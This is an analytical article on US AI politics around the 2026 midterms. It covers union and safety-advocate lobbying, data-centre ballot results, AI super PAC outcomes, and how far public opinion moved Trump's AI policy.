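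Labour is divided over AI. Construction unions lobby for data centres in Congress, statehouses and town meetings because their members build them (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). They don't need to persuade Trump, who also argues that data centres create jobs. But younger union members in Michigan told a Democratic adviser that they feared for the careers they were just starting. Workers like them have no obvious way to reach the president. Trump's science council is supposed to study what new technologies mean for workers, but none of its members is from a union.

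Groups worried about catastrophic risk have worked mainly through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Bessent and other senior officials "get it" and were encouraging Trump to adopt safeguards. Some conservative activists wanted Bessent to become the new AI tsar. Others told Trump that an AI attack on the financial system could wipe out his family's fortune. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development, according to CBS News. Trump replied to a similar proposal in September by saying that his government "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control".

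### What the elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They have 260 of 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. From January they will choose which bills reach the floor and which investigations Congress opens.

Democrats still can't pass an AI law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so they must win over at least four Republicans, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) points out. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, overriding him takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. AI may also have to wait, because The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) names health-care votes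 as early priorities. It attributes the election result to anger over prices, the Iran war and corruption.

Data centres were nevertheless prominent in the campaigns. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both campaigned on unease about them and defeated Republican incumbents, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Hinojosa beat Abbott despite his late change of position. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of data centres and won.

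Surveys seem to disagree about how much this mattered. In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Most of the gap is probably due to the questions, since a voter can call many issues major factors, but Cygnal apparently asked for the main one. If so, AI decided few votes by itself but added to many people's dissatisfaction with Republicans.

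After accounting for party, ideology and demographics, the survey researchers found that opponents of data centres were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic. This doesn't establish that the issue won Democrats votes, because some people may have turned against data centres out of dislike for Trump, who kept defending them.

Local ballots are better evidence of what people want because they had consequences. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 votes. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 measures that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these results. But places that hold such votes usually have a dispute already, so they may not be typical.

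### How the super PACs' candidates fared

Leading the Future, the network that favours light regulation, backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races still uncalled at the time of the count. Public First, which favours stricter rules, backed 17, of whom 10 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

The industry's higher success rate is weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that its strategy was to run advertisements on issues such as immigration, if necessary without mentioning AI. The industry's side won when the two networks fought directly over Alex Bores in New York. But the victory led to a backlash among OpenAI's employees, and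 the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

Leading the Future also spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship but ended up favouring state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California. Both are Democrats who ran in a good year for their party, so it is also hard to tell how much AI policy contributed to their wins.

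### Whether opinion moved policy

| Date | Opinion and protest | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | His pollsters urge federal AI rules to protect children | Signs the order against state AI laws |
| February–March 2026 | 63% tell Pew that AI is advancing too quickly | Proposes overriding state laws, with protections for children |
| June–July 2026 | Opposition to local data centres reaches 61% | Signs the order on reviewing new models |
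| August 2026 | Abbott turns against developers; New York's governor orders a one-year ban on large data centres | Calls towns that refuse data centres "backwards and poor" |
| 14 September 2026 | Fabrizio sends his memo | Says "it's all a hoax" and "data centers are great" |
| Late September 2026 | 64% tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast | Rejects "brakes", then hosts the signing of a voluntary safety accord |
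| November 2026 | Democrats win Congress | Threatens to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad; announces "joint guardrails" with China |

The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed between February and September, while Trump's policy on new models changed a great deal. Steady public opinion cannot explain the timing of those changes, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos better explains the June order. The public probably would have supported a stricter order. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 64% of Republicans backed a "formal review process" for new models, the Miami Herald reported. But the group ran the poll a week after Trump signed the June order, so the result cannot have persuaded him.

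Opinion on data centres did change, and Trump defended them more aggressively. The September accord might have been an attempt to reassure voters five weeks before the election. If so, it did not follow Fabrizio's advice that candidates make clear that conditions on data centres would be enforceable, not voluntary commitments from technology companies. According to Axios, he argued that this would present a candidate as imposing rules on the companies rather than defending them.

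Republicans facing election responded more to public opinion than Trump did. Mike Rogers, Trump's chosen Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down" AI development. Ken Paxton, Trump's pick for the Senate in Texas, promised to hold AI companies liable for harm to children and to ban data centres on rural land. Public opinion has therefore probably changed Congress and the states more than it has changed the president.

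### Why Trump kept to an unpopular position

Kremer blames Trump's advisers, and some other conservatives single out David Sacks. Such advisers may have reinforced Trump's views, but Fabrizio and Bessent were advising him too, so having such advisers does not explain why he listened to one side over the other.

Steinhauser thinks Trump was "really worried about the financial impacts" of slowing down. This is more convincing, and it fits an administration official's account in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) that Trump's interest grew when he saw the size of the investments. A large carmaker might promise $5 billion or $10 billion, while AI companies could promise far more. Trump announced a $500 billion AI investment with Sam Altman the day after his inauguration, long before the backlash over data centres. Because growth depended heavily on AI spending,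 he had reason to worry more about a slowdown than about bad polling.

His position was also more popular among his own supporters than in the country as a whole. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), about 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home. Trump could therefore believe that his base agreed with him about AI and objected only to having data centres nearby.

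Trump may also have doubted that people would base their votes on the subject. Opinions on it are not very settled. When Annenberg asked the same people about local data centres twice, four months apart, their answers had a correlation of only 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. And Trump cannot run for president again, so the candidates who asked him to change course had more to lose than he did.
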